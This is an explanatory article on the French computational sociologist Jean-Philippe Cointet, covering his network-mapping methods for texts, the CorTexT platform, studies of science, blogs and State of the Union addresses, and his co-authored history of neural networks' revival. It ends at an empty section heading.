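# Jean-Philippe Cointet: career, text-mapping methods and work on the history of AI

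## From engineering and complex systems to the sociology of science

Jean-Philippe Cointet is a French computational sociologist at the médialab, a research laboratory of Sciences Po in Paris. He studies social life with programs and large datasets, and specialises in text. He designs methods that turn thousands of articles, posts or speeches into maps of who talks about what, and he created CorTexT, an online platform where other researchers run such analyses. Readers interested in AI are most likely to come across his name on "Neurons spike back", the 2018 history of the return of neural networks that he wrote with Dominique Cardon and Antoine Mazières. His laboratory biography, Sciences Po médialab's *Jean-Philippe Cointet*, lists it among his selected works. He also lectures on what large language models change for social scientists, the subject of a conference keynote announced in CAIH's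 *Jean-Philippe Cointet*.

### Career

Cointet trained as an engineer at École Polytechnique and took his doctorate there in complex systems, the study of how large-scale patterns arise from many local interactions. His biography on the CorText platform's website, *Jean-Philippe Cointet*, dates the doctorate to 2009 and places it at CREA, Polytechnique's research centre in applied epistemology. He was already working there in 2007, when David Larousserie described one of his first studies of political blogs in the magazine Sciences et Avenir (Larousserie (2007), *De l'influence des blogs sur la presse*). Larousserie quotes him as saying there was enough work left "for three years".

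By 2009 Cointet had a second affiliation, with the agricultural research institute INRA. Both affiliations appear on *Socio-semantic dynamics in a blog network* (2009), a conference paper he wrote with the sociologist Camille Roth. The paper's library record lists the INRA unit as Sciences en Société, at Marne-la-Vallée, east of Paris. The site was becoming a centre for the study of science and innovation. The French research-evaluation agency, Hcéres, counts the INRA unit and the creation of CorTexT in 2009 among the steps that led to LISIS, an interdisciplinary laboratory on science, innovation and society. The national directory of research structures, RNSR, lists LISIS's parent bodies as INRAE (INRA's successor), the national research centre CNRS and Université Gustave Eiffel.

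In 2017 Cointet defended his habilitation, the French qualification to supervise research, at the École normale supérieure (ENS). In the manuscript, *La cartographie des traces textuelles comme méthodologie d’enquête en sciences sociales* (Cointet, 2017), he argues that network mapping is a method of social inquiry in its own right. He was an associate professor at the médialab in 2019, according to *Cointet, Jean-Philippe*, his entry on the academic video platform Canal-U. His title is "Professor" in CorTexT's biography and "Researcher" in the médialab's.

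The médialab opened in 2009 as a support centre for other Sciences Po researchers and became a research unit in 2012. At the end of 2022 it had six permanent academics and ten permanent support staff, according to Hcéres' *Rapport d’évaluation de l’unité médialab* (2024). Engineers and designers work on its projects alongside the sociologists. Cardon, Cointet's co-author on the AI history, directed the lab from 2017 to 2022. The Social Science Research Council's project page, *Sciences Po médialab*, describes Cointet as an associate researcher at INCITE, a centre in the sociology department at Columbia University in New York. FOSDEM's 2023 speaker biography, *Jean-Philippe Cointet*, still listed this affiliation.

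### The thesis: people and concepts in one system

A student of complex systems might turn to scientists and bloggers partly because they leave good records. The *French Roadmap for complex Systems 2008-2009* (2009), a research agenda for the field, singles out scientific communities because an observer can follow their collaboration and citation networks, and the papers they produce, over time. It also treats a scientific community's language as evolving along with the community's activity.

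Cointet's thesis, *Social and semantic dynamics in knowledge communities, morphogenesis and diffusion* (2009), describes a knowledge community as having both a social network of people who interact and a semantic network of concepts with its own structure. He argues that the two evolve together. Two researchers interested in the same topic are more likely to write a paper together, and the paper then changes what each of them works on. Studying only the collaborations or only the vocabulary would miss one of these effects.

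He separates three processes in these communities. Morphogenesis, a term from biology, is how structure forms, including which groups and hierarchies appear and which regular habits of individuals produce them. Phylogeny is how those structures later change, for example how one cluster of research topics turns into another. Diffusion is how information moves through the networks, and he asks which features of their structure speed it up or block it.

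In the 2007 blog study of diffusion, Cointet, Emmanuel Faure and Roth followed about thirty French political blogs and six news sites through November 2006, recording each day which of them mentioned any of 75 keywords. They then estimated what would happen to a topic the next day. According to Larousserie's figures, a topic nobody mentioned had a 90% chance of staying unmentioned, and one that only the "independent" blogs discussed had a 62% chance of vanishing. A topic that had spread across all the blogs without reaching the press had a 15% chance of breaking out the next day and a 30% chance of staying where it was.

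Those odds are modest and come from a single month, and timing alone is weak evidence of influence because a newspaper and a blog can react separately to the same speech. For their 2009 paper, Cointet and Roth used a stricter test, counting a diffusion event only when a blog posted a web address and, at the same time, linked to another blog that had already posted it. Together, all such events for one address form what they call its diffusion subgraph, the visible trail of one video or news story. The stricter test misses every blogger who copies without giving credit.

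### How texts become networks

The semantic half of Cointet's thesis and most of his later work depend on a few standard techniques from scientometrics, the quantitative study of science through its publications, authors and citations.

Co-word analysis links terms that appear in the same documents. Suppose there are four abstracts. The first contains "brain" and "neuron", the second "brain", "neuron" and "gene", the third "brain" and "gene", and the fourth "heart" and "gene". The link between "brain" and "neuron" and the link between "brain" and "gene" both have a weight of 2, since each pair appears in two abstracts. These equal weights don't show that "neuron" appears only with "brain", while "gene" also appears without it. Analysts usually correct for how common each term is, and the choice of correction changes the map.

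A co-citation network uses reference lists instead of words. If three later papers cite both an older genetics paper and an older microscopy paper, those two have a co-citation link of weight 3, even if they never cite each other. The link depends on later citations, so it can keep growing long after both papers are finished. For the same reason, a paper published last month barely shows up on such a map.

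Either method soon yields a tangle of thousands of links. Community detection divides it into groups with many links inside and few between them. Imagine six terms: "brain", "neuron" and "spinal cord" all linked to one another, "heart", "blood" and "vessel" likewise, and a single link from "spinal cord" to "blood". That makes seven links of equal weight. A common score for a proposed division is modularity:

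Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of links inside a group, m the number of links in the whole network, and d the total number of link ends attached to the group's members. The first part is the share of links that fall inside the group, and the second is the share expected there by chance if every term kept its number of links. Cutting the example at the bridge gives 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. Moving "spinal cord" into the heart group lowers the score to about 0.12, and putting all six terms in one group gives exactly 0. An algorithm searches for the division with the highest score. It usually finds some division even in a network with no meaningful groups, so someone who knows the field still has to interpret the result.

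### Embryologists and bloggers

*Social and semantic coevolution in knowledge networks* (Roth and Cointet, 2010) is the fullest published test of the thesis's main idea. It compares two communities that have little in common except that their members produce texts and refer to one another.

The first consists of biologists who study the zebrafish. Roth and Cointet took 6,641 papers published between 1999 and 2006 from the Medline database, and linked any two of the 15,204 authors who had written a paper together. The second consists of 1,066 American political blogs that the firm Linkfluence monitored from November 2007 to February 2008, during the presidential primaries. Here a link means that a post on one blog cites another blog with a hyperlink.

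To add the concepts, they merged the different forms of each word, removed uninformative words such as "example", and asked specialists in each field to help choose a short list of frequent and telling terms, 65 for the zebrafish and 80 for the blogs. They then linked each person to every listed concept that person had used. These links form what Roth and Cointet call the socio-semantic network. Together with the social network, which links people to each other, it makes up an "epistemic network". Unlike a co-word map, an epistemic network has no direct links between concepts.

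Most of the measures come in pairs, one for each side of the network. A person's "social capital" is the number of people linked to them, and their "semantic capital" is the number of concepts they have used. Roth and Cointet admit that this is a very minimal sense of "capital". Both are distributed very unequally in both communities. The two correlate fairly strongly among the biologists (0.67) and much less among the bloggers (0.38). Biologists with few collaborators generally work on a narrow set of topics, whereas a blogger whom hardly anyone cites may still write about many topics.

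To see how new links form, they calculate a propensity, which is the number of new links between pairs of a given kind divided by the number of such pairs. If 20 new collaborations arise among 1,000 pairs of authors who share a co-author, and another 20 among 100,000 pairs who are four steps apart, the counts are equal but the first kind of pair is a hundred times as likely to connect. In the real data, propensity falls steeply with distance in both communities, and a new link is most likely between two people who are already linked.

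Similarity of interests is also measured as a distance. Each person has a profile of concepts in which rarer concepts count for more, and the distance between two people is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their profiles. It is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for people with no concept in common. Bloggers with closer profiles were more likely to cite each other for the first time. In the companion paper by Cointet and Roth, blogs at a distance below 0.2 were about ten times as likely to do so as blogs at an average distance, and about a hundred times as likely as blogs with very different profiles. Repeat citations were likely between very similar blogs and even more likely between very dissimilar ones. Quarrels between opponents would produce that pattern, but the counts don't measure tone.

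Biologists also prefer similar partners, but they are most likely to collaborate when their profiles are slightly less than identical, as if they wanted someone who brings something new. After the collaboration, their profiles are much more similar. Roth and Cointet point out that part of this increase is an artefact, because all co-authors are assigned every concept in their paper's abstract.

In both communities, new links go more often to people who already have many. Network scientists tend to explain this by attraction, meaning that newcomers seek out the well known. Roth and Cointet observe that activity alone would produce the same curve, since a biologist who writes more papers has more co-authors, famous or not. Among the biologists, activity correlates almost perfectly with both kinds of capital. The correlation is much weaker among the bloggers, and their curve is flatter. That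 seems a good reason to doubt that attraction is a universal law of such networks.

Roth and Cointet define an epistemic community as a set of people and a set of concepts such that every person has used every concept and no other person or concept could be added. If exactly three biologists have used "brain", "neuron" and "gene", and share no other concept, those people and terms make up one community. Each biologist may also belong to several other communities, whereas the community detection described above puts each member in a single group. The number of communities grows so fast that Roth and Cointet could compute them only for a random sample of 150 people from each dataset. A few combinations of topics brought together a large share of the sample, and a great many brought together only a handful of people.

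Roth and Cointet's main result is that the overall structure changed little even as individuals kept joining and forming new ties. They divided each dataset into eight equal periods, years for the biologists and half-months for the blogs. Between the first and last periods, the number of links grew ten- to fifteenfold, so more than 90% of the final links were new. Yet the inequality in both kinds of capital and the tendency of a person's contacts to know each other stayed roughly constant, as did the size distribution of the larger epistemic communities after the earliest periods.

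This stability is somewhat less surprising than it looks, because in their data a link never disappears. Each period contains all the earlier ones, and the later periods overlap heavily, which by itself smooths the curves. Still, inheritance from the first period cannot explain the stability, because so few of the final links date from then. A more serious limit is that the list of concepts stays the same throughout, so the method can record that more biologists have taken up a topic, but it can hardly show one topic splitting into two.

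## Mapping how a scientific field changes

To show one topic splitting into two, a method must let the groups of terms change from one period to the next. Around the time of his thesis, Cointet worked on this problem with David Chavalarias of the Complex Systems Institute in Paris. Their paper *The Reconstruction of Science Phylogeny* (2009) describes how to draw a separate map for each period and then link them. The result is a science phylogeny, a reconstruction of how clusters of research terms arise, split, merge and disappear. Biologists usually draw a phylogeny as a tree, but this one is a network because research fields can also merge.

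In *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution* (2013), Chavalarias and Cointet simplified the method and tried it on another subject. They renamed the network a "phylomemy", after Richard Dawkins's "meme", though they don't claim that ideas evolve by the same laws as genes.

### From a corpus to clusters

The work starts with a search query. For the 2009 paper, Chavalarias and Cointet searched the Medline database for papers that mention any of a few words associated with network approaches in biology, such as "network", "hub" and "feedback", and found about 2.4 million. In 2013 they took about 200,000 articles with the stem "embryo" in the title or abstract from the Web of Science, a citation database. A broad query catches researchers who work on the subject under another name, whom a narrow query would miss, but it also collects more papers that only happen to use the word.

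The next step is choosing the terms. Library keywords are ready-made and consistent, but the librarian may have picked terms that are too general or put the emphasis in the wrong place, a problem known as the "indexer effect". Chavalarias and Cointet therefore used a program to extract words and phrases from the texts. In 2009 a single word had to occur more than 100 times, a two-word phrase more than 10 times and a three-word phrase at least 5 times. Historians of science then removed uninformative terms, which left 834. In 2013 specialists found only a little over ten irrelevant terms, which Chavalarias and Cointet kept to limit human intervention. Removing terms by hand makes the clusters easier to read, but it also makes the data reflect the remover's idea of the field.

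For each period, the program then counts the papers in which two terms appear together. Longer periods base each link on more papers but make it harder to date a change. The 2009 maps cover four-year sliding windows between 1987 and 2007. The 2013 maps cover single years, and a trial with three-year periods gave much the same results.

Raw counts favour common terms, so the next step turns them into a measure of proximity. In an invented example, term A is in 200 papers, term B in 50, and both in 40. Then 80% of B's papers contain A but only 20% of A's papers contain B, which suggests that B is the narrower term. A symmetric measure hides this. The standard "proximity index", the square of the joint count divided by the product of the two separate counts, gives 1,600/10,000 = 0.16 in both directions. The measure that Chavalarias and Cointet used in 2009, pseudo-inclusion, can keep the two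 directions apart:

P_α(i, j) = [ (n_ij/n_i)^α × (n_ij/n_j)^(1/α) ]^min(α, 1/α)

Here n_i and n_j are the numbers of papers that contain each term, n_ij is the number that contain both, and α is a positive number that the analyst chooses. With α = 1, the formula reduces to the proximity index. With α = 2, it gives about 0.53 from B to A and 0.19 from A to B, and as α grows, the two values approach 0.8 and 0.2. The 2013 paper uses those plain shares directly because they are easier to interpret, and reports that other measures generally led to similar results. Neither version corrects for small counts, so a term that shares 4 of its 5 papers with another also has a share of 80%.

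In 2013, Chavalarias and Cointet formed clusters by keeping only the links above a cut-off, treating them all as equal, and looking for cliques, which are groups in which every term is linked to every other. A term can belong to several cliques, which suits words that different specialties use in different senses. Community detection is tidier, but it puts each term in only one group, even when the term is ambiguous. The disadvantage of cliques is that a link just above the cut-off counts as much as a very strong one, and Chavalarias and Cointet admit that their cut-off is arbitrary. There are also many cliques, with 7,759 in the 2009 network even after excluding those with fewer than four terms.

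### Linking the periods and checking the result

To decide whether a cluster continues an earlier one, Chavalarias and Cointet use the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of terms the two clusters share divided by the number of distinct terms across the two. Suppose a cluster in one year contains "tumour", "apoptosis", "cell cycle" and "mutation", and a cluster in the next year contains "tumour", "apoptosis", "cell cycle" and "checkpoint". They share three of five distinct terms, so the similarity is 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the second cluster counts as the same field with one new term, but at 0.7 the same papers count as the end of one field and the start of another.

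A cluster can also have several parents. The program compares each later cluster with every earlier cluster and every combination of them, and picks the best match. For example, a later cluster of five terms might contain all three terms of one earlier cluster and two of the three terms of another. The overlap is 3/5 with the first parent, 2/6 with the second and 5/6 with the two combined, so the program records a merger. If one earlier cluster is the best match for two later ones, it has split. An older method for tracking social groups allowed each group at most one parent and one child, which gives simpler lineages but rules out mergers and splits.

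Low thresholds produce a few huge branches held together by weak resemblances, while high thresholds produce many short branches and leave a lot of clusters unconnected. In 2009 Chavalarias and Cointet used the texts of the papers to look for a middle value. They gave each cluster an "empirical quality", the share of papers that mention all its terms multiplied by a score for how rare those terms are. "Cancer", "DNA damage", "apoptosis" and "checkpoint" together describe a piece of research more precisely than "disease", "molecule", "cell" and "division". At a threshold of 0.33, clusters with a parent or child had on average almost twice the quality of clusters with neither, and no other value separated the two groups better.

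This check requires an extra database search for every cluster, so a measure computed from the map alone would be more convenient. But in the 2009 results, empirical quality correlates only weakly with an index based on pseudo-inclusion (between 0.14 and 0.19) and hardly at all with density, which measures the strength of the links inside a cluster (between 0.03 and 0.08). Even these small correlations are statistically significant because there are thousands of clusters. Specialists are also still needed. They vetted the vocabulary in both papers, but sensible terms can still produce a lineage that a historian of the field would reject.

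### Do fields have a life cycle?

Chavalarias and Cointet found that clusters with both a parent and a child scored higher on their structural measures than clusters that were just appearing or about to vanish, and that isolated clusters scored lowest. Young branches tended to be bushy and older ones nearly linear. The cancer part of the 2009 network, for example, had two bushy groups of branches, one on DNA and one on the proliferation of tumours. These had moved closer through shared concepts such as apoptosis (the programmed death of cells). The branches on tumours and the immune system were nearly linear.

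The results were clearer in the embryology corpus, where density rose after a field appeared and fell before it disappeared. Clusters in mid-life were up to twice as dense as the average, and low-density clusters were up to 40% more likely to be in decline than high-density ones. Density also dipped around splits and mergers. New terms were unusually common at splits, while mergers tended to recombine terms already in use elsewhere. Chavalarias and Cointet speculate that researchers turn to more exploratory work when a field loses vitality. The same patterns appeared in a second corpus, of about 140,000 biomedical papers about networks.

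The sociologist Michel Callon and his colleagues had already suggested in 1991 that dense clusters would last longer. But part of the result may come from the method. Most links in a dense cluster are well above the cut-off and survive small fluctuations in the counts, while those in a loose cluster are close to it, and losing just one breaks the clique. Some fields would then appear to die even if researchers had hardly changed what they were doing. Both corpora are also biomedical. Singh, Barme and colleagues still described most empirical work on the subject as case-by-case in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2022).

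### CorTexT

Running all these steps takes programming skills and computing power that many social scientists don't have. CorTexT offers much of the procedure through a web browser, including an improved version of the term extraction from the 2013 paper.

Cortext began in 2008 with a project supported by IFRIS, a Paris-region institute for the study of research and innovation. LabEx SITES, a French research programme, supported it next, and Université Gustave Eiffel's *CorTexT, a platform for researchers in the humanities and social sciences* (2024) also lists the European project RISIS2 as a funder. An INRA unit ran the platform from 2010 to 2014, and LISIS has run it since 2015. The web application, CorTexT Manager, had its first major version in 2011 and its second in 2016.

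Cointet was one of several people who built it. The médialab's page on the tool credits him, Philippe Breucker, Guillaume Orsal, Marc Barbier and Lionel Villard, and the recommended citation for the 2016 version lists him second of fifteen people. An old profile on the platform's website describes him as its scientific director. Villard, a lecturer at the engineering school ESIEE Paris, now heads the platform, Breucker is its technical director, and Cortext's *Partners* page lists Cointet.

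A user registers, uploads a corpus, such as a spreadsheet or an export from a newspaper archive, and chooses analyses from a menu. The application can extract phrases and names, draw networks of terms, people or both, follow them over time, and place addresses on a map. A user could, for example, compare how newspapers and researchers discussed hydroxychloroquine during the Covid-19 pandemic. The service is free, and CNRS Sciences humaines & sociales' *La Lettre* (2026) reports more than a thousand users a year, in dozens of countries. According to the training slides in Cortext's *Information extraction and socio-semantic analysis for the social sciences and humanities* (2026), any method will run on any variable. This helps people explore, but the software won't stop them from producing an attractive map that means nothing.

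### Synthetic biology

Raimbault, Cointet and Joly (2016) made most of the maps in *Mapping the Emergence of Synthetic Biology* with CorTexT. Synthetic biology applies engineering to the design of living organisms, and its practitioners disagree about what it includes. Raimbault and colleagues started with every Web of Science record that contained "synthetic biology", then added eleven related phrases approved by four specialists and ended up with 4,605 papers.

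They then drew two maps, a co-citation network of the 100 most cited references and a co-word map of 200 terms, and divided both by community detection. The references fell into four approaches:

- Biobrick engineering treats genes as standard parts for building circuits. It is the most cited and most central approach.
- Genome engineering assembles whole genomes or reduces them to the minimum a cell needs.
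- Metabolic engineering changes the chemistry of microbes so that they produce drugs or fuels.
- Protocell creation tries to build simple living systems from scratch, and is on the margins of the map.

The word map has different clusters, but they match the approaches well. Papers that combine the references of protocell creation with the vocabulary of artificial cells are more than five times as common as chance would predict. Researchers in the four approaches therefore differ in both the work they cite and the words they use. *Epistemology of synthetic biology*, a 2023 paper, points out that three of the approaches correspond to an earlier classification by the philosopher Maureen O'Malley and that the fourth, metabolic engineering, is an addition to it. Metabolic engineering is an older field, and Raimbault and colleagues think that some of its work has simply taken on a new label.

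They also argue that the field has been stabilising since 2010. The share of each year's authors who were new to the corpus fell from 89% in 2004 to 70% in 2014. Some of that fall would occur in any corpus, because everyone is a newcomer at the start. Their other indicator, co-authorship, is more convincing. The share of authors linked directly or indirectly in a single co-author network grew steadily from 2008 and reached 51% by 2015, though it is around 80% in other life sciences.

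Finally, they ranked the authors by citation impact and position in the collaboration network. Of the top 30, 25 worked at American institutions. Raimbault and colleagues found biographical data for 29 of them. Of those 29, 27 had applied for patents and 17 had founded companies. Since the ranking was not based on business activity, this is good evidence that the field's leading scientists are also its main link to industry.

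### State of the Union addresses

In *Lexical shifts, substantive changes, and continuity in State of the Union discourse* (2015), Alix Rule, Cointet and Peter Bearman applied the approach outside science. Their corpus is the 227 State of the Union addresses that American presidents made to Congress between 1790 and 2014, about 1.76 million words in total. Rule and Bearman, of Columbia University, designed the study. Cointet contributed the analytic tools and worked with them on the analysis.

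They first compared the vocabulary of every pair of addresses. The best single dividing line was 1917, when the United States entered the First World War, and the vocabulary changed faster after that. It changed only slightly more when a new president took over, by an average of 0.33 or 0.34 from one year to the next, compared with 0.31 under the same president.

Comparing vocabularies can show when a break occurred but not what happened to the topics. To trace the topics, Rule and colleagues divided the corpus into ten overlapping periods of 40 years, linked terms that appeared in the same paragraph, and used community detection to group the terms into clusters. They then connected clusters across periods with a measure that gives more weight to terms at the centre of a cluster. The result looks like a river system, in which topics split, merge and end.

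Older clusters about statecraft and political economy gave way to clusters about foreign and domestic policy. But the modern topics had appeared before the war, and the stream about the welfare state began in the late nineteenth century as a moralised debate about reform. The Civil War and Reconstruction form a stream that lasts only two periods and barely disturbs the rest of the system. This contradicts many textbooks, but Rule and colleagues cite historians who argue that the Civil War did not settle the underlying debate about states' rights.

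Overlapping 40-year periods can't date a change to a single year, so the case for 1917 depends mainly on the simple comparison of vocabularies. Rule and colleagues say that the break doesn't coincide with any change in how presidents delivered the address. But Woodrow Wilson had brought back the spoken address in 1913, and four years is a small gap on a scale of two centuries, so speaking to an audience could account for some of the new vocabulary.

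### How maps mislead

The query used to collect papers can introduce the most serious error. Six of the eleven phrases that Raimbault and colleagues added to "synthetic biology" name gene circuits, gene networks or standard parts, and none names a metabolic pathway. Papers on gene circuits can therefore match several more search phrases than papers on metabolic engineering, which may be one reason biobricks look so central. Raimbault and colleagues estimated that irrelevant papers in the corpus have a negligible effect, but the effect of papers the query missed is harder to assess, and comparing the two maps doesn't help because both lack the same papers.

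Building the corpus in another way reveals query bias. Shapira, Kwon and Youtie (2017) did this for the same field in *Tracking the emergence of synthetic biology*, taking search terms from a set of benchmark papers. Repeating the 2016 maps on their corpus would be a fair test of how central biobricks are. A simpler check is to ask specialists for a list of important papers and see how many the query finds. Neither check makes up for what the database leaves out, and Cortext warns of biases in language and coverage in its training slides.

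If researchers rename a technique, its cluster loses terms and may seem to die while a new field appears next to it. A co-citation network would reveal the mistake, because authors in the "new" field keep citing the same older works as those in the "dead" one. Conversely, a topic may seem continuous because a word has survived. In the early State of the Union addresses, "confederacy" appears with "members" and refers to the organisation of the states. In the Civil War period it appears with "self-government" and "union". A fixed dictionary would count both uses as the same topic, whereas a separate map for each period shows that the word's neighbours have changed.

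Rule and colleagues prefer such maps to topic models, statistical methods that sort words into topics, partly because the analyst usually must choose the number of topics in advance. Their own method also has settings, such as the length of the periods and the similarity needed to connect two clusters. A long stream can also drift until its first and last clusters have no term in common, even if each link is sound. Rule and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a political debate can continue after its vocabulary has changed, but a reader should compare the two ends before accepting that they are about the same thing.

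The 2013 embryology study used an arbitrary threshold to link periods. Varying it changed the number of clusters of a given kind, such as emerging or declining ones, by up to a factor of ten, but the average pattern of rising and falling density stayed the same. The study therefore provides considerably better evidence for a typical life cycle than for the birth or death of any particular field in a given year.

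## Reconstructing the return of neural networks with Cardon and Mazières

Artificial intelligence is harder to map than embryology because its researchers have never agreed on what belongs to the field. In symbolic AI, machines reason by applying explicit rules to symbols. In connectionist AI, whose current form is deep learning, networks of simple units learn from examples. For decades, symbolic researchers controlled the name "artificial intelligence" and treated neural networks as a dead end. Today most people who say "AI" mean neural networks. Cointet set out to explain this reversal with Antoine Mazières and the sociologist Dominique Cardon, who had written a 2015 book on algorithms.

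Mazières had mapped machine learning, the methods by which programs learn from examples, in his 2016 thesis at Université Paris Diderot. He later worked in Berlin on the sociology of algorithms. His Centre Marc Bloch profile there, *Dr. Antoine Mazières*, also lists studies that use surnames to estimate the diversity of professions and image analysis to measure how popular films represent women. The trio note on the web page for their joint paper, *Neurons spike back*, that it draws partly on Mazières's thesis and that their names are in alphabetical order, so no part of it can be credited to Cointet alone.

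### The ImageNet upset of 2012

The French original of the paper, *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), opens with a computer vision conference in October 2012. Teams had competed to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using 1.2 million labelled images from the ImageNet database. A vision researcher, called V. in the paper, recalls that the three leading teams had error rates between 27% and 28%. Geoffrey Hinton's group, newcomers to vision, then announced 17%. The winners' paper gives 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, so V. misremembers the figures but is roughly right about the gap.

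The specialists had spent years writing procedures to find edges, corners and changes in contrast. Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky had instead trained a very large network on the images themselves, using graphics processors. Fei-Fei Li, who had started ImageNet, asked Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, whether these models differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. According to V., LeCun happily replied that they were exactly the same.

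Cardon and colleagues see the episode as the arrival of the inductive machine, whose model is produced from data instead of being programmed in. To filter spam the older way, a programmer might write a rule that any message containing "lottery" is junk. To build an inductive machine, the programmer supplies thousands of messages that people have already sorted. The computer works out which words matter and outputs the filtering program, which programmers previously had to supply along with the data.

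### Three searches and three interviews

Cardon and colleagues searched the Web of Science three times in February 2018. The phrase "artificial intelligence" returned 27,656 publications, which they used to map co-citations among the 100 most cited authors. A list of connectionist terms, such as "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep learning", returned 106,278 publications. A list of symbolic terms, such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Prolog", returned 65,522. They used the two larger collections to plot the ratio between cited connectionist and symbolic publications from 1935 to 2005.

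Community detection splits the map into two groups, one centred on Hinton, LeCun and the psychologist David Rumelhart, and the other containing the founders of symbolic AI, among them John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. On the timeline, connectionism leads in the early years, symbolic AI from the 1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionism again from the mid-1990s.

They also interviewed three French computer scientists who had taken part in the revival, and kept them anonymous to preserve their blunt way of talking. The paper quotes two of them, V. and a deep-learning pioneer called F. Everything else comes from published histories, technical papers and recorded interviews with well-known researchers.

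### World, calculator and horizon

To compare machines built sixty years apart, Cardon and colleagues divide each into three parts. The world is its input data, the calculator is its computation and the horizon is its objective. Their history has four stages:

| Machine | World | Calculator | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics (connectionist) | The machine's surroundings | A "black box" | Negative feedback |
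| Symbolic AI | A "toy" world | Logical reasoning | Solving a problem |
| Expert systems (symbolic) | Experts' knowledge | Choosing among hypotheses | Examples and counterexamples |
| Deep learning (connectionist) | Massive data turned into vectors | A deep neural network | Reducing the error on an objective |

Cybernetics was the study of self-correcting systems in the 1940s and 1950s. The mathematician Norbert Wiener designed an anti-aircraft device that predicted a target's path, compared the prediction with the actual path and used the error to improve the next prediction. Such a machine works without a plan or internal picture of an aeroplane. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a formal neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum passes a threshold. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added a way of learning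 the weights and called the result the perceptron. His hardware version had 400 photocells and used electric motors to change the weights.

McCarthy later admitted that he had coined "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid being associated with cybernetics and having to argue with Wiener. The symbolic programs that followed didn't need to be shown the right answers, because correct rules would produce them, but they worked only in small artificial settings such as draughts, geometry or a room with a few objects. Between 1964 and 1974, the small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford nonetheless received 75% of the AI research money from the US Air Force and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

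Expert systems, which flourished in the 1980s, modelled a larger world. Their builders interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into IF–THEN rules. MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections, had 600 of them. As the rules multiplied and began to conflict, programmers attached probabilities to them. Logic alone could then no longer determine whether an answer was good, so experts had to supply examples, which brought machine learning into symbolic AI. The most ambitious project, Cyc, was an attempt to write down common sense. Cardon and colleagues joke that everyone in AI admired it and nobody used it. According to Liu's essay collection *Yuxi on the Wired*, Cyc had 30 million rules after forty years and had taken 2,000 person-years of work.

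Deep learning reverses the approach of symbolic researchers, who tried to put both the world and the horizon inside the calculator. Connectionists removed human rules from the calculator so that the data would supply the objective as well as the input. For example, an image of a rhinoceros comes with the label "rhinoceros", and the network is trained only to reproduce such labels with as few errors as possible.

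### How the connectionists won

LeCun's remark that the models hadn't changed raises the question of why they took so long to succeed. The main algorithm, backpropagation, had become widely known in 1986. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 0.8 when the right answer is 1. Backpropagation starts from this error and works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. By 1989 LeCun had used the method to read handwritten postal codes, and banks later adopted such networks to read cheques.

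V. calls the period that followed a "colossal winter". From 1995 to 2007, according to Cardon and colleagues, conferences rejected papers on neural networks and few institutions would fund the research. Most machine learning researchers preferred support vector machines, a method from 1992 that did very well on small datasets and had a better mathematical foundation.

The quarrel was about convexity. The total error of a support vector machine, plotted against its adjustable values, is shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps going downhill is sure to reach the bottom. The same plot for a neural network has many valleys, and training may end in one that isn't the lowest. F. remembers opponents whose only argument was "it's not convex". In 2007, after the main machine-learning conference had turned them down, the connectionists held their own session at a Vancouver hotel and bused the audience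 there. LeCun argued that when experiments keep showing something that theory can't guarantee, the theory is inadequate.

The amount of data finally settled the matter. LeCun's early postal-code work used 9,298 digits. The later standard digit set had 60,000 images, enough to show that networks worked but not for them to beat the alternatives decisively. ImageNet grew to 14 million images in 21,841 categories, labelled by thousands of people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. On data of this size, support vector machines required too much computation, while the networks' many local minima proved less of a problem than theorists had feared. By 2009 graphics processors could also train a network up to seventy times faster.

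The argument is persuasive because it explains how the same idea could fail in 1997 and win in 2012. It also answers sociologists who dismiss deep learning as naive faith in "raw" data, because engineers first had to make the data raw. They broke images into pixels and sounds into frequencies, and they gave each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear around it, so that "house" and "apartment" have nearly the same list. Cardon and colleagues treat induction as something people had to build and defend against opponents.

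### Where the theory went, and what to criticise

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières also reject the popular claim that big data made theory unnecessary. People still decide how many layers a network has, how they connect and what counts as an error. The three write that a fully connected network produces nothing. This is too strong, since simple ones read handwritten digits quite well, but they are right that the design matters. A convolutional network, the kind that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, processes an image in small tiles and combines the results in later layers. Its designers don't describe a rhinoceros to it, but they build in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture.

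Cardon and colleagues recommend that critics of AI examine the composition of the data, the architecture and the objectives set for training. If a bank trained a model on its past loan decisions, for example, the model could repeat an old prejudice that appears nowhere in the code. Many critics instead look for bias in programmers' intentions, as if a programmer had written it in as a rule. Cardon and colleagues find this paradoxical, since the programmers are trying to remove their own ideas from the calculation.

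The advice is useful, but the contrast with intentions is less sharp than it sounds. A company that trains a recommender to maximise clicks has chosen that objective on purpose, and someone also has to choose whose past decisions it learns from. Cardon and colleagues do say that critics should stay alert to the strategic aims of digital companies. A critic who follows their advice will often still end up examining someone's intentions, though more likely a manager's than a programmer's.

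According to its record, a talk also titled *Neurons spike back* extends the argument to society, with the hypothesis that machine learning represents people by individual traces of behaviour instead of by categories. Researchers using a conventional survey might predict people's purchases from their age and occupation, whereas a web service can use what each person clicked on last week.

Cointet has also discussed AI publicly, in a two-hour session recorded by Canal-U with the computer scientist Marc Schoenauer, Nadine Hilgert and Roman Ikonicoff. The session's summary traces AI back to the 1950s and Alan Turing. The paper starts earlier, with McCulloch and Pitts, which makes neural networks older than the field that later excluded them. Cardon presented this history in January 2022 at a seminar on the critique of AI, announced in Centre Borelli's *Séminaire CIA*. Machine learning course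 slides from GDR IAMAT also cite the paper, just after explaining that logistic regression, a standard statistical method, amounts to a neural network with one neuron.

### Where the maps and the story disagree

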